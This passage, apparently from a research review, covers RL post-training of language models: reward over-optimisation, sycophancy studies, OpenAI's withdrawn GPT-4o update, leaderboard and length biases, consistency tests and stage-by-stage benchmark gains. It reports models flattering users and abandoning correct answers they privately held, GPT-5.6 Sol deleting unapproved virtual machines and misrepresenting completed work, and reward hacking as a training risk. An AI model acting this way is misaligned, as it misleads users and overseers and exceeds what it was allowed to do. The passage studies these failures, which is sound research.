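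A developer could stop training at the peak, but the training score doesn't show where that is. Finding it takes a second, more trustworthy measure, such as careful expert checks on a sample of answers. A stronger penalty on the KL divergence keeps the model closer to its starting point, but it also prevents some real improvement. Better reward models can move the peak further out, and new ratings of the trained model's own answers can show where the old reward model overrates them. Correcting for one known bias may not be enough. In the 2024 experiments with DPO-like methods, a correction for length didn't stop over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

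### Length, lists and agreement

Raters reward some qualities that are only loosely related to correctness. Wen, Zhong and colleagues cite studies in which people approved of flawed answers because the answers were long, assertive or agreeable. They also describe a 2023 experiment in which a model trained on upvotes from a question-and-answer site learned to write longer, lower-quality answers.

A reward model can easily learn to recognise length, lists and bold type, since this takes no understanding of the content. Preferring these features can be reasonable, because a longer answer may contain more useful information and a list can make steps easier to follow. To check whether raters are responding to layout rather than content, a tester can give them the same content as a paragraph and as a list, and see whether they rate the list as more accurate.

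Agreement is a more serious problem because it can change the content of an answer. Sycophancy is the tendency of a model to tell users what they want to hear, for instance by dropping a correct answer when they object. Researchers have usually blamed it on training from human preferences. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested this on three open models whose developers had released versions from each stage of training. Two of the models went through SFT, DPO and then RLVR:

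| Sycophantic responses | Model | Pre-training | SFT | DPO | RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drops a correct answer after pushback | OLMo 3 7B | 78.4% | 60.5% | 63.8% | 67.9% |
| | Tülu 3 8B | 59.0% | 50.9% | 45.1% | 45.7% |
| Agrees with the user's stated opinion | OLMo 3 7B | 71.6% | 79.6% | 81.8% | 93.5% |
| | Tülu 3 8B | 72.1% | 84.8% | 92.0% | 93.5% |
| Protects the user's self-image | OLMo 3 7B | 52.9% | 83.9% | 87.9% | 86.8% |
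| | Tülu 3 8B | 47.5% | 74.5% | 73.7% | 74.0% |

Most of the sycophancy was already present after SFT. Across all three models, preference training raised it in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average. This is good evidence against preference data being the only cause, but none of these models went through RLHF with a reward model. Their preference stage used DPO or a related method, which isn't RL as defined here. The largest late rise came during RLVR, where the reward is supposed to depend on correctness and not approval. OLMo 3's agreement with opinions rose from 81.8% to 93.5% in that stage.

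The origin of sycophancy also depends on its kind. In Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, all four pre-trained models tested already gave weight to a claim in the prompt, and more weight if it came from a professor. But they mostly kept their answer when a user objected without giving a reason or an alternative. Every version trained further changed its answer more often. The high rates after pre-training in the first two rows of the table may not conflict with this, because the objections there escalated to arguments and citations, and it is hard to hold a comparable conversation with a model that hasn't learned to chat.

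RL can also reduce sycophancy if the reward targets it. *Pressure, What Pressure?* (2026) reports that GRPO with a reward split into separate components made five open models 15 to 17 points less likely to follow a wrong answer suggested in the prompt. The models became only 0 to 4 points less likely to give way to a follow-up objection.

### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then the main ChatGPT model, on Friday 25 April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the system prompt that Sunday night to limit the damage and began restoring an earlier version on Monday.

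The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. An invented example shows how a change in weights could do this. Suppose a user describes a bad business plan:

| Reply | Main reward | User-feedback reward | Total at 80/20 | Total at 60/40 |
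|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points out the flaw | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.84 | 0.68 |
| Praises the plan | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.72 |

Neither reward has changed its verdict, but at the new weights the flattering reply scores higher, so RL will make it more likely.

OpenAI can't say exactly how much the thumbs ratings contributed. The update also changed how the model used memory and newer data, and each change had looked beneficial on its own. Still, OpenAI's own account describes a deployed flagship model that got worse after its rewards changed, which is more direct evidence than experiments on small models can provide.

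OpenAI released the update after its standard evaluations looked good and users in a small trial liked the new model. That trial measured thumbs ratings, preferences and usage, so it could hardly reveal that users were approving of the wrong thing. Some expert testers reported that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but no test before release measured sycophancy, and OpenAI relied on the positive results.

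Afterwards, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and treat problems such as hallucination, deception and unreliability as reasons to block a launch, even if it could not measure them exactly. It also planned an optional trial phase for users who wanted to give direct feedback. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* adds that the company was refining its training techniques and system prompts to steer the model away from sycophancy.

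### Sycophancy in 2026 models

Tests of newer models give very different rates depending on what the user pushes for. Yang, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Sycophancy Score*, tested eight models with reasoning switched off, including Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3 Flash. After each model's first answer, a scripted user pushed for a particular answer in three further messages. Leaving out conversations where the model had already endorsed that answer, the final replies accepted it this often:

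| What the user pushed for | Accepted |
|---|---|
| A wrong answer to a well-established factual question | 1.3% |
| A wrong puzzle answer that one clue refutes | 6.4% |
| A wrong puzzle answer that takes at least four clues to refute | 29.7% |
| An exact figure for something nobody can know | 8.0% |
| One side of a contested policy question | 13.1% |
| A personal choice | 77.0% |

A personal choice has no correct answer and supporting it may be reasonable, so the 77% isn't an error rate. The puzzle results are more informative, and they show that much of what looks like flattery in this test is a model deferring on something it can't work out. On the harder puzzles, models gave in 35.5% of the time when they couldn't solve the puzzle reliably and 3.5% of the time when they could. At maximum reasoning effort, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna didn't give in on any of the harder puzzles.

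That explanation doesn't fit all the evidence. Tang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *SPINE*, had a language model play a stubborn user with a false belief, such as that traffic lights detect cars with weight sensors in the road. The simulated user adapted its arguments to the replies for up to 25 turns. Of 100 false beliefs, GPT-5.6 Terra ended up asserting 65, Claude Sonnet 5 asserted 74, DeepSeek V4 Pro asserted 92 and Gemini 3.1 Pro asserted 97. Each total includes two to eight cases in which the model never stated the correct position to begin with.

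Where the researchers could read a model's reasoning, it still contained the correct position in 50% to 89% of the analysed turns in which the model gave in. In the traffic-light conversation, DeepSeek's reasoning described agreement as a lie and included a plan to add a corrective note, but the reply left the note out. More reasoning wouldn't obviously help there. The figures are less certain for Claude Sonnet 5 because it also served as the judge. A human annotator agreed with its verdicts in 88 of 100 sampled turns.

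Even the ranking of models depends on how the user objects. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, asked models whether the actions in 240 short stories were wrong, then replayed each conversation with and without a line of pushback. They counted only the extra changes of verdict that the pushback caused:

| Model | User states the opposite opinion | User mildly questions the answer |
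|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | +38.1 points | +4.7 points |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | +25.5 points | +4.0 points |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +13.1 points | +21.7 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +2.9 points | +15.2 points |

Across ten models, the rankings under the two kinds of pushback were almost unrelated, with an average correlation of −0.01. Anyone who claims that a new flagship is less sycophantic therefore needs to say which kind of pressure the developer tested. Changing an answer isn't always a fault. On arithmetic problems, one model reworked the calculation under pressure and corrected itself, while another dropped correct answers without showing any work.

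### Public preference rankings

Approval also decides a model's place on public leaderboards. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) describes how Chatbot Arena works: a user writes a prompt, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for the more helpful one. The site turns the votes into ratings with the Bradley–Terry model, the same assumption that underlies reward models, on a scale borrowed from chess. If two models have ratings $R_A$ and $R_B$, the chance that a voter prefers A is

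$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

A lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of the votes, and a lead of 10 points about 51%. The rating measures how often people prefer a model's answers, and those people may check the facts but don't have to.

Style control is the leaderboard's main correction for appearance. It adds differences in length and in the numbers of headings, lists and bold passages to the equation, and estimates how much each one affects the vote. Suppose model A wins 60% of its votes against model B, a lead of about 70 points. If the equation attributes 52 of those points to A's longer and more heavily formatted answers, the adjusted lead is 18 points, or about 53% of votes. If better models write longer answers because they cover more, the correction removes some credit they deserve. It also doesn't adjust for agreement or false confidence, which are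 harder to count than length or formatting.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reports that Chatbot Arena let a few developers, including Meta, Google and Amazon, test several versions of a model privately and publish only the score of the one they chose. In the paper's simulation, picking the best of ten versions raised the top score by about 100 points. Chatbot Arena's operators disputed the simulation and replied that all developers were welcome to submit more models, and that it wasn't unfair if some did more testing than others.

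How far such a score misleads depends on where the 100 points come from. If ten identical versions each got 3,000 votes against evenly matched opponents, chance alone would put the best score about 10 points above the true rating. With 300 votes each, the gap would be about 31 points. The part of the lead due to chance should shrink as the published model collects new votes. A gain of 100 points would need real, lasting differences in how much voters like the versions. Choosing the most popular of ten versions is best-of-n selection against human approval, so it can lead to over-optimisation even when every vote is genuine.

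### Correcting a health score for length

Rubrics can reward length too, because a longer answer has more chances to meet the criteria. OpenAI corrects for this in the GPT-6 Astra card when it reports results on HealthBench and HealthBench Professional, a version built around clinicians' questions. An answer of 2,000 characters keeps its score. On HealthBench Professional, every 500 characters beyond that cost 1.47 points, and shorter answers gain points at the same rate. Astra's answers averaged 3,185 characters and scored 68.2 before the adjustment:

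$$68.2 - 1.47 \times \frac{3185 - 2000}{500} = 68.2 - 3.5 = 64.7$$

This makes little difference to the comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol, whose answers were only slightly longer, at 3,228 characters on average. On the original HealthBench, where the penalty is 2.99 points per 500 characters, the adjustment moves GPT-5.5 from first place to last among these three models:

| Model | Professional: raw | Adjusted | Original: raw | Adjusted | Average length, original |
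|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 57.2 | 51.8 | 58.4 | 56.5 | 2,313 characters |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 64.1 | 60.5 | 55.6 | 57.0 | 1,764 characters |
| GPT-6 Astra | 68.2 | 64.7 | 56.9 | 58.3 | 1,760 characters |

GPT-5.5's successors therefore improved on HealthBench Professional with or without the penalty, but whether they improved on the original test depends on the penalty. OpenAI considers the Professional version more informative and says the original is nearing the point where noise limits what it can show about frontier models.

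A fixed penalty per character is also crude, since it penalizes an important warning as much as padding. It can't be right for very short answers either. On HealthBench Hard, where the penalty is 3.92 points per 500 characters, an empty answer with a raw score of zero would get 15.7 points, compared with Astra's 36.6.

Testers can use the same formula and still get results that aren't comparable. *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) uses it to score GPT-5.6 Sol with reasoning switched off and reports 41.2 on HealthBench Hard, where OpenAI reports 33.1. The average answer lengths were nearly the same, about 1,700 and 1,751 characters, so the eight-point difference must come from something other than length, such as the grader or the model's settings.

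## Consistency across repeats, rewordings, long conversations and new versions

A company that has a chat model sort its customer emails every morning needs the model to succeed each time. Most benchmark scores are averages over many different questions, so they can't show whether a model that gets a request right today will also get it right tomorrow, when the request is reworded, at the end of a long conversation, or after the developer's next update.

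### Counting repeated tries

If a tester asks each question $k$ times, there are several ways to score the answers. Average accuracy is the share of all tries that succeed. The measure called pass@k is the share of questions on which at least one try succeeds, and pass^k is the share on which every try succeeds. If a model has a 90% chance of success on each of five independent tries, it will almost certainly succeed at least once, but it will succeed all five times only about 59% of the time:

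$$1 - 0.1^5 = 0.99999, \qquad 0.9^5 \approx 0.59$$

Success rates for the constraints within a single request also multiply. A model that meets each of twenty constraints 98% of the time meets all twenty about 67% of the time. To meet all twenty 90% of the time, it would need to meet each one about 99.5% of the time.

Real failures aren't independent. A model that misreads a request will probably break several of its constraints at once, and a question that defeats a model today will often defeat it tomorrow. Two models with the same average can therefore behave very differently:

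| Model | Average | At least one of five | All five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% chance of success on every question | 90% | 99.999% | 59% |
| Always right on 90% of questions, always wrong on the rest | 90% | 90% | 90% |

Real models fall between the two. If each question has its own fixed chance of success and the average is $\bar p$, the share of questions answered correctly on all $k$ attempts lies between $\bar p^{\,k}$ and $\bar p$. GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5% of AA-AnalystAgent questions correctly on all five attempts, so by the same bounds its average success rate could be anywhere from 62.5% to about 91%.

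Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following*, ran each prompt from IFEval, the test of simple checkable constraints, ten times on four open models:

| Model | Accuracy | All ten, if tries were independent | All ten, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 92.1% | 44% | 85.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 87.6% | 27% | 71.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | 85.2% | 20% | 67.0% |
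| Qwen2.5-7B | 73.0% | 4% | 53.0% |

The comparison is approximate because the accuracy figures come from runs in which the model always chose the most probable token, while the repeats used random sampling. But the gap is far too large for this difference in sampling to explain. Multiplying average accuracy by itself greatly underestimates how consistent these models are.

### Repeated runs of 2026 models

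The different ways of counting can also rank current flagships differently. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026) gives coding agents, which are models that work on software with tools, engineering tasks in codebases they don't know. Each agent gets five runs per task:

| | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Runs with full credit | 26.6% | 23.4% |
| Tasks with full credit at least once | 47 | 36 |
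| Tasks with full credit on all five runs | 9 | 15 |

Opus 5.5 is the better choice for someone who can run a task several times and check the results. It is also slightly more likely than Astra to earn full credit on one attempt at a randomly chosen task. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* recommends Astra to users who need a single attempt to be right, which doesn't quite follow from this result. Astra's results are more predictable, though, so a user who has seen it complete a task can be more confident that it will do so again.

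A model's benchmark score can stay steady even when its results on individual tasks vary. Claude Fable 5.1 had the most stable overall score of all the models, varying by only 0.4 points between rounds of runs, but it was the least consistent on individual tasks. Its good and bad runs cancelled out across the benchmark.

Studies disagree about whether newer models are more consistent. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) finds moderate gains in reliability on τ-bench, where agents use tools to help simulated customers, but barely any on GAIA, a set of questions for general assistants. Agents tended to choose similar kinds of action each time but varied the order. In contrast, *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) finds that newer models solved the tasks within their reach more often across repeated runs on every benchmark it covers except HealthBench.

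Part of the disagreement may come from leaving out tasks a model never solves. The exception, HealthBench, is important here because it tests open-ended answers to health questions, which makes it closer to ordinary chat than the benchmarks for mathematics, coding and security. But OpenAI thinks HealthBench is close to its noise ceiling, so it may no longer detect a gain.

### Small changes to a request

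People rarely phrase a request the same way twice, so repeating an identical prompt is an easy test of consistency. Dong and colleagues wrote what they call cousin prompts, which are nearly the same request with small differences. One original prompt is for a blog post of at least 400 words about getting a good night's sleep. A cousin might reword this, add a request for plain text with a blank line between paragraphs, or change the length to around 450 words.

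Their measure, reliable@k, gives a model credit for a group of $k$ prompts only if the model passes all of them. The benchmark, IFEval++, has 541 groups of ten. Each group contains an original IFEval prompt, three rewordings, three versions with an extra requirement, and three with a changed constraint or task. The extra requirement is a distraction, and the scoring program checks only the original constraints. GPT-5-mini screened the new prompts and could see the scoring code. In a trial, it caught 2,997 of 3,000 prompts that the team had deliberately made faulty.

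All 46 models did worse on the groups than on the originals. GPT-5 did best, but it fell from 95.9% on single prompts to 78.4% on groups of ten, a relative fall of 18.3%. The largest relative fall was 61.8%, for Qwen3-0.6B, a tiny model. Newer models generally did better than older ones from the same developer, but the tests predate GPT-6.

Any model will score lower when it has ten chances to fail instead of one. Llama 3.3 70B fell from 92.1% to 85.6% when it had to pass the same prompt ten times, and to 71.0% when it had to pass ten variants of that prompt. Varying the prompt therefore lowered its score by about 15 points more than repetition alone.

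Some of those 15 points reflect harder requests rather than inconsistency, since writing around 450 words is harder than writing at least 400. Rewording alone reduced GPT-5's reliability fairly little. It passed all four prompts in 90.4% of groups made up of an original and three rewordings, compared with 88.7% when the constraints or tasks changed and 86.5% when requirements were added.

Consistency also varied a lot by constraint. Across six leading models, average accuracy on requests for a title was 99.1%, and the models passed all ten cousins in 96.0% of groups. When the answer had to be entirely in capital letters, those figures were 79.7% and 38.7%. On requests for JSON, GPT-5's accuracy was 88.8%, but it passed all ten cousins in only 52.9% of groups. That percentage matches 9 groups out of 17, so it is a rough estimate. Constrained decoding could also prevent invalid JSON.

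The most effective remedy Dong and colleagues tried was to have the model write several answers and let a program choose one that met the constraints. With three answers per prompt, Qwen3-4B overtook Llama 3.3 70B, a model more than seventeen times its size, and the benefit levelled off at about twelve answers. This method gives a good answer whenever at least one try succeeds, but only if software can recognise that answer, which is easy when checking a word limit and much harder when checking a justification.

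More reasoning usually helped, especially for GPT-5-mini, though it made Qwen3-32B less reliable. SFT on additional cousin prompts raised Qwen2.5-7B's score from about 35% to over 45%, while SFT on a general set of instructions slightly lowered it. The additional cousin prompts came from the same IFEval originals as the test, so the gain may not carry over to other kinds of request. Telling a model to follow instructions better didn't help.

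### Instructions spread over several messages

People often leave out details that they add later in a conversation. Laban and Hayashi (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, tested this by splitting complete instructions across several messages. One of their maths problems concerns Jay, who makes 20 snowballs an hour, loses 2 to melting every 15 minutes and wants 60. In the split version, the user first asks only how long before Jay is ready for his snowball fight. Later messages supply the rate, the target and the melting. A model that answers before the user mentions the melting might say three hours, but the right answer is five.

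The experiment covered 15 models and 600 instructions for six tasks: writing code, querying databases, calling software tools, solving maths problems, describing tables and summarising documents. Each model tried every instruction ten times in each of three forms: the original, the pieces together in one message, and the pieces spread over a conversation. In the conversations, GPT-4o-mini played the user and revealed at most one piece per message.

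When models received all the pieces in one message, they kept about 95% of their original performance, so cutting alone did little harm. When the pieces came one at a time, performance fell by 39% on average. GPT-4o, one of the flagships that Srivastava and Aggarwal credit with exceptional reliability, kept only 58% of its original performance. Two reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek R1, lost about as much as the others.

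Laban and Hayashi separated ability from consistency by comparing each model's good and bad runs on the same instruction. They define aptitude as the 90th percentile of the ten scores, and unreliability as the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles. In split conversations, aptitude fell by 16% and unreliability rose by 112%. On average, a model's best and worst runs on the same instruction were about 50 points apart.

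They conclude that models lose mainly reliability rather than ability, but this depends on a generous definition of ability. Four of the six tasks are pass-or-fail, scored 100 or 0. With the usual way of calculating percentiles, a model that passes two runs out of ten has the same aptitude, 100, as one that passes all ten. A fall from ten successes to two would therefore count entirely as unreliability. The 39% loss in average performance doesn't depend on this definition.

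Models often gave a full answer too early, filling the gaps with assumptions, and then relied on that answer even when new information contradicted it. They also gave too much weight to the first and last messages. At the lowest temperature, which makes a model almost always choose its most probable token, GPT-4o's unreliability fell from 17.8 to 2.8 points when it received complete instructions. When the instructions were split across a conversation, unreliability stayed at around 30 points because a small difference in an early reply could still change the later ones.

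Repeating the information helped somewhat. On four of the tasks, GPT-4o scored 93.0% when it got complete instructions at the start and 59.1% when they were split across messages. Adding a final message that restated every piece raised the split score to 76.6%, still well below the score GPT-4o achieved without its own earlier wrong attempts in the conversation. A user whose conversation has gone wrong may therefore do better to start a new one with all the requirements in the first message.

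Unlike many real users, the simulated users never pointed out a mistake, and they revealed information in unusually small pieces. But in a smaller experiment with GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, performance also fell when the instruction came in just two parts. Laban and Hayashi think their results underestimate the problem, since the simulated users always supplied everything the model needed by the end. The effect also depends on the task. Performance didn't fall when each message added two sentences to translate, because the new sentences didn't change the translation of the old ones.

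Newer flagships have the same weakness, though it is slightly less severe. The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* reports that Laban's team repeated the test with newer models and found a 33% loss, down from 39%. Python coding improved most, with some models losing only 10% to 20%. *What if LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026) found losses in all five models it tested, and the models that did best with complete instructions weren't necessarily those that lost least. Search doesn't remove the problem either. In *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026), the search method that worked best with complete questions lost the most points when the questions came in pieces.

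Conversation length seems to matter less than whether the instruction is complete. *MIRAGE* (2026) tests how well models use evidence from earlier in a conversation. GPT-5 kept 94% of its initially correct answers at a depth of 80k, while the open models lost more, by widely varying amounts.

Training can also reduce the drop in performance considerably, at least in small models. *Found in Conversation* (2026) uses supervised fine-tuning (SFT) to teach a model to hold back its answer while information is missing, then trains its last reply to match the one it would give if the full instruction came in one message. This raised Llama 3.1 8B's score on split instructions from 44.7% to 71.7%, so premature answering does not appear to be a fixed limit of language models.

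### Whether each version improves on the last

A model can also change from one day to the next when its developer updates it. In 2023, Chen, Zaharia and Zou reported that GPT-4 had become worse at some tasks between versions. Others replied that changed behaviour isn't the same as lost ability. For example, if a new version puts formatting marks around its code, a program that runs the answer directly will report an error even though the code is as good as before. This objection is fair, but such a change can still break software that a company has built on the model.

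GPT-5's update of 3 October 2025 was a clearer trade-off. OpenAI wanted its default ChatGPT model to respond better to people in distress, and consulted more than 170 mental health experts. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) compares the new version with the one from August:

| Test | August | October |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable replies, mental health | 27.3% | 92.6% |
| Acceptable replies, emotional reliance | 50.7% | 97.6% |
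| SimpleQA, accuracy | 46% | 44% |
| SimpleQA, hallucination rate | 49% | 52% |

The gains are far too large to be due to chance, although OpenAI built the first two tests around cases that its existing models handled badly, which favours the newer version. The update brought no improvement on SimpleQA's factual questions. With about 4,000 questions, chance could easily produce a 2-point difference between two equally good models, so the fall in accuracy may not reflect a real change. The 3-point rise in hallucinations is probably real, but OpenAI rounded both figures, so the true rise could be close to 2 points.

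Progress has also been uneven over longer periods. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 card of July 2026 compares several generations on the same tests. The first two columns of scores below are health results adjusted for length, and the others are the percentage of acceptable replies in long conversations with simulated, deliberately difficult users:

| Model | HealthBench Professional | HealthBench Hard | Mental health | Emotional reliance | Self-harm |
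|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 39.6 | 25.4 | 75.3 | 85.7 | 90.4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 45.9 | 34.3 | 97.5 | 95.3 | 95.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 48.1 | 29.1 | 98.5 | 98.5 | 97.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 51.8 | 31.5 | 82.0 | 91.5 | 86.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 60.5 | 33.1 | 99.1 | 95.3 | 85.6 |

Scores rose with every release only on HealthBench Professional. On HealthBench Hard, GPT-5.6 Sol still scored below the original GPT-5's 34.7, and GPT-6 Astra was the first to pass it, with 36.6. GPT-5.5 did much worse than GPT-5.4 in all three kinds of simulated conversation. GPT-5.6 Sol recovered on mental health but not on self-harm, where it scored 1.2 points below GPT-5.5. OpenAI doesn't give the number of conversations, so we can't tell whether a difference that small is real.

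A statistically significant drop in a test score may not show up in real use either. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) reports that the August version of GPT-5.6 Sol did significantly worse on the self-harm test than GPT-5.5 Instant, the model it replaced, but trials with real users showed no increase in undesirable replies. OpenAI said it would investigate the discrepancy. The test's simulated users are meant to be difficult, so they may provoke failures that are rare in ordinary conversations.

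The July card also reports a decline in following directions. On coding tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond what the user intended more often than GPT-5.5 did. In one case, a user had allowed it to delete three particular virtual machines (computers simulated in software). When it couldn't find them, it picked three others without asking, stopped the programs running on them and removed working files. It later acknowledged that unsaved work might have been lost. OpenAI stresses that such behaviour remained rare, and suspects it is partly due to the model's greater persistence at high reasoning settings.

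In other respects, GPT-5.6 Sol did better than GPT-5.5 in simulated ChatGPT conversations. It misrepresented what work it had completed about 30% less often and concealed uncertainty 10% less often. OpenAI called these changes significant at a threshold of 0.1 and didn't correct for the number of comparisons. At that threshold, about one comparison in ten would look significant even if nothing had changed, so the smaller improvement needs confirmation.

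The next flagship, GPT-6 Astra, seems to have reversed at least some of the decline on coding tasks. In OpenAI's simulation of its staff's coding work, it received far fewer serious flags for misbehaviour than GPT-5.6 Sol. Those flags also cover other faults, so they don't show how much less often Astra exceeds what users asked for, or whether it does so less often than GPT-5.5 did.

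## How much of the improvement is due to reinforcement learning

If a new flagship meets 80% of the constraints in a test and its predecessor met 70%, the extra ten points may come from RL, better pre-training text or new example answers for SFT. The new model may also think for longer before it answers, or search the web. Changes to the software around a model can improve its answers without further training. OpenAI limited GPT-4o's flattery by changing the system prompt, and constrained decoding made its JSON more reliable.

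To measure what RL contributed, researchers have to change only the training and keep everything else the same. They can train one copy of a model with RL and another without it, then give both the same test with the same system prompt, tools and time to think. Or they can save a copy after each stage of training and test every copy.

Outsiders can't measure how much of a closed flagship model's improvement is due to reinforcement learning. *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) reported that most successful models came with little information about their post-training, which is all the training after pre-training. On 20 November 2024, none of the top 50 models on Chatbot Arena had public post-training data. Developers have since described some of their rewards, such as the one OpenAI used to get GPT-5 to admit that a task was impossible, but we can't tell from these descriptions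 how much a reward contributed to a benchmark score.

In the abstract of their 2026 revision, Srivastava and Aggarwal promise to separate gains due to scale from gains due to the training objective. In their sentence about flagship models, however, they don't separate them and credit RL signals alone.

### Whether Llama 3 fits the claim

Llama 3 is the easiest of the four flagships to check, because Meta described its training in a technical paper. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta used a reward model for rejection sampling, in which the model writes several answers to a prompt and the reward model picks the best. Meta used the chosen answers, along with other examples, for SFT. It then applied DPO, mostly on the latest preference data, which it had collected with the best models from earlier rounds.

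*LLMs4All* (2025), a review of language models across academic fields, adds that Meta also tried PPO, the standard RL algorithm used for InstructGPT, but chose DPO after finding that it needed less computing power for large models and performed better.

DPO isn't RL as defined here, and rejection sampling is a borderline case. Rejection sampling resembles RL in that the model produces answers, the reward model scores them, and SFT makes the chosen ones more likely. But the rejected answers have no effect, whereas GRPO would make them less likely, and the chosen answers stay the same while the model changes.

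Srivastava and Aggarwal count DPO as RL, so their sentence about Llama 3 is consistent with their definition. But a reader who takes it to mean RLHF with PPO would be wrong about how Llama 3 was trained. The example supports the weaker claim that human preferences and a reward model helped shape a flagship model.

### Scores after each stage

Ouyang and colleagues reported that InstructGPT followed explicit constraints more reliably than GPT-3, but that comparison combines the effects of SFT and RL.

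Tülu 3 allows a closer look. Ai2 built these models on Meta's pre-trained Llama 3.1 and published the version from each stage. The last stage is RLVR on maths problems and on constraints that a program can check. Lambert and colleagues give scores for the largest model, with 405 billion parameters, and Pyatkin and colleagues give them for the 8-billion-parameter model:

| Test | Model | After SFT | After DPO | After RLVR |
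|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 8B | 72.8 | 81.1 | 82.4 |
| IFEval | 405B | 82.4 | 85.0 | 86.0 |
| IFBench | 8B | 20.7 | 25.5 | 28.9 |
| AlpacaEval 2 (preferred answers) | 405B | 30.4 | 49.8 | 51.4 |
| MATH (competition problems) | 405B | 63.4 | 59.9 | 67.3 |
| PopQA (factual recall) | 405B | 55.7 | 55.4 | 55.5 |

On IFEval, RLVR accounts for 1.3 of the 9.6 points that the small model gained after SFT, and for 1.0 of the large model's 3.6. One point is five or six prompts and could be due to chance. DPO improved both instruction following and preference scores more than RLVR did. RLVR helped most clearly in competition maths, where it more than made up for the drop after DPO. Factual recall hardly changed at any stage, which suggests that factual knowledge comes mainly from pre-training.

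Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Instruct, which starts from the same pre-trained model, scored 88.4 on IFEval in the same comparison, 2.4 points more than Tülu 3 after RLVR. Meta used rejection sampling and DPO rather than PPO or GRPO, so a high IFEval score evidently doesn't require RL, unless rejection sampling and DPO count as RL.

How much of the improvement is attributed to a training stage also depends on its place in the sequence. RLVR came last in Tülu 3, so it could only add what SFT and DPO had left to gain. In a later experiment, Pyatkin and colleagues trained the 8B model with much more intensive RL on constraints. DPO added 8.3 points to the IFEval score when no RL followed, but when RL did follow, models that had gone through DPO scored only 3.9 points higher than those that had skipped it, so DPO's share of the final score has no single value.

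*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese developer's report on its reasoning model, gives IFEval scores for a model of flagship size at several points in training:

| Version | Latest training | IFEval |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | RL alone, rewarding correct answers and reasoning inside the right tags | 46.6% |
| R1 Dev1 | SFT on thousands of conversational examples | 71.7% |
| R1 Dev2 | RL rewarding correct answers, format and use of a single language | 72.0% |
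| R1 Dev3 | SFT on reasoning and general examples | 78.1% |
| R1 | RL on reasoning and general requests, with reward models for helpfulness and safety | 83.3% |

R1-Zero was a separate experiment that skipped SFT, and R1's development did not continue from it. RL raised R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME 2024, a school mathematics competition, from 15.6% to 77.9%, but the model still failed more than half of IFEval's prompts and mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning. Training also rewarded the model for putting its reasoning inside tags, but learning this one format didn't teach it to follow formats that users asked for.

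In the main series, the first RL stage raised the IFEval score by 0.3 points and the second raised it by 5.2. The SFT between them added 6.1 points, using about 800,000 examples according to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024). The first RL stage mainly rewarded correct reasoning, while the second also rewarded helpful answers to general requests. That is probably why the second stage improved instruction following more, but the scores don't prove it. DeepSeek included general requests and preference rewards only in the last 400 of the second stage's 1,700 steps, because longer training on them could lead to reward hacking.

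The preferences came from an earlier model, DeepSeek-V3, so they weren't human judgments either. The model compared each pair of answers four times in random order, and DeepSeek kept 66,000 pairs with a clear winner. DeepSeek also made sure that winners and losers were of similar length across the dataset, so that the reward model wouldn't just learn to prefer longer answers.

### Rewarding compliance directly

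Tülu 3 used RLVR to reward both maths and following constraints, while Pyatkin and colleagues rewarded only following constraints. They added as many as five or six checkable constraints to ordinary requests, sampled 16 answers to each, and scored the answers with programs. The constraints came from IFEval's 25 types and from 29 new types, none of which appear in IFBench.

Reinforcement learning raised the DPO version of Tülu 3 8B from 81.1% to 92.2% on IFEval and from 25.5% to 44.6% on IFBench. The IFBench gain matters more because it came on types of constraint absent from the model's training. That gain was uneven, with success rising from 7.0% to 48.1% on constraints about words but only from 45.3% to 53.1% on counting constraints.

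The same checking programs can also produce preference pairs for DPO, by matching an answer that meets every constraint with one that doesn't. Pyatkin and colleagues compared the two uses on the same prompts:

| Starting point | Method | IFEval | IFBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | DPO on constraints | 76.9% | 25.2% |
| SFT | GRPO on constraints | 85.8% | 28.6% |
| SFT and general DPO | DPO on constraints | 79.7% | 29.3% |
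| SFT and general DPO | GRPO on constraints | 89.7% | 30.6% |

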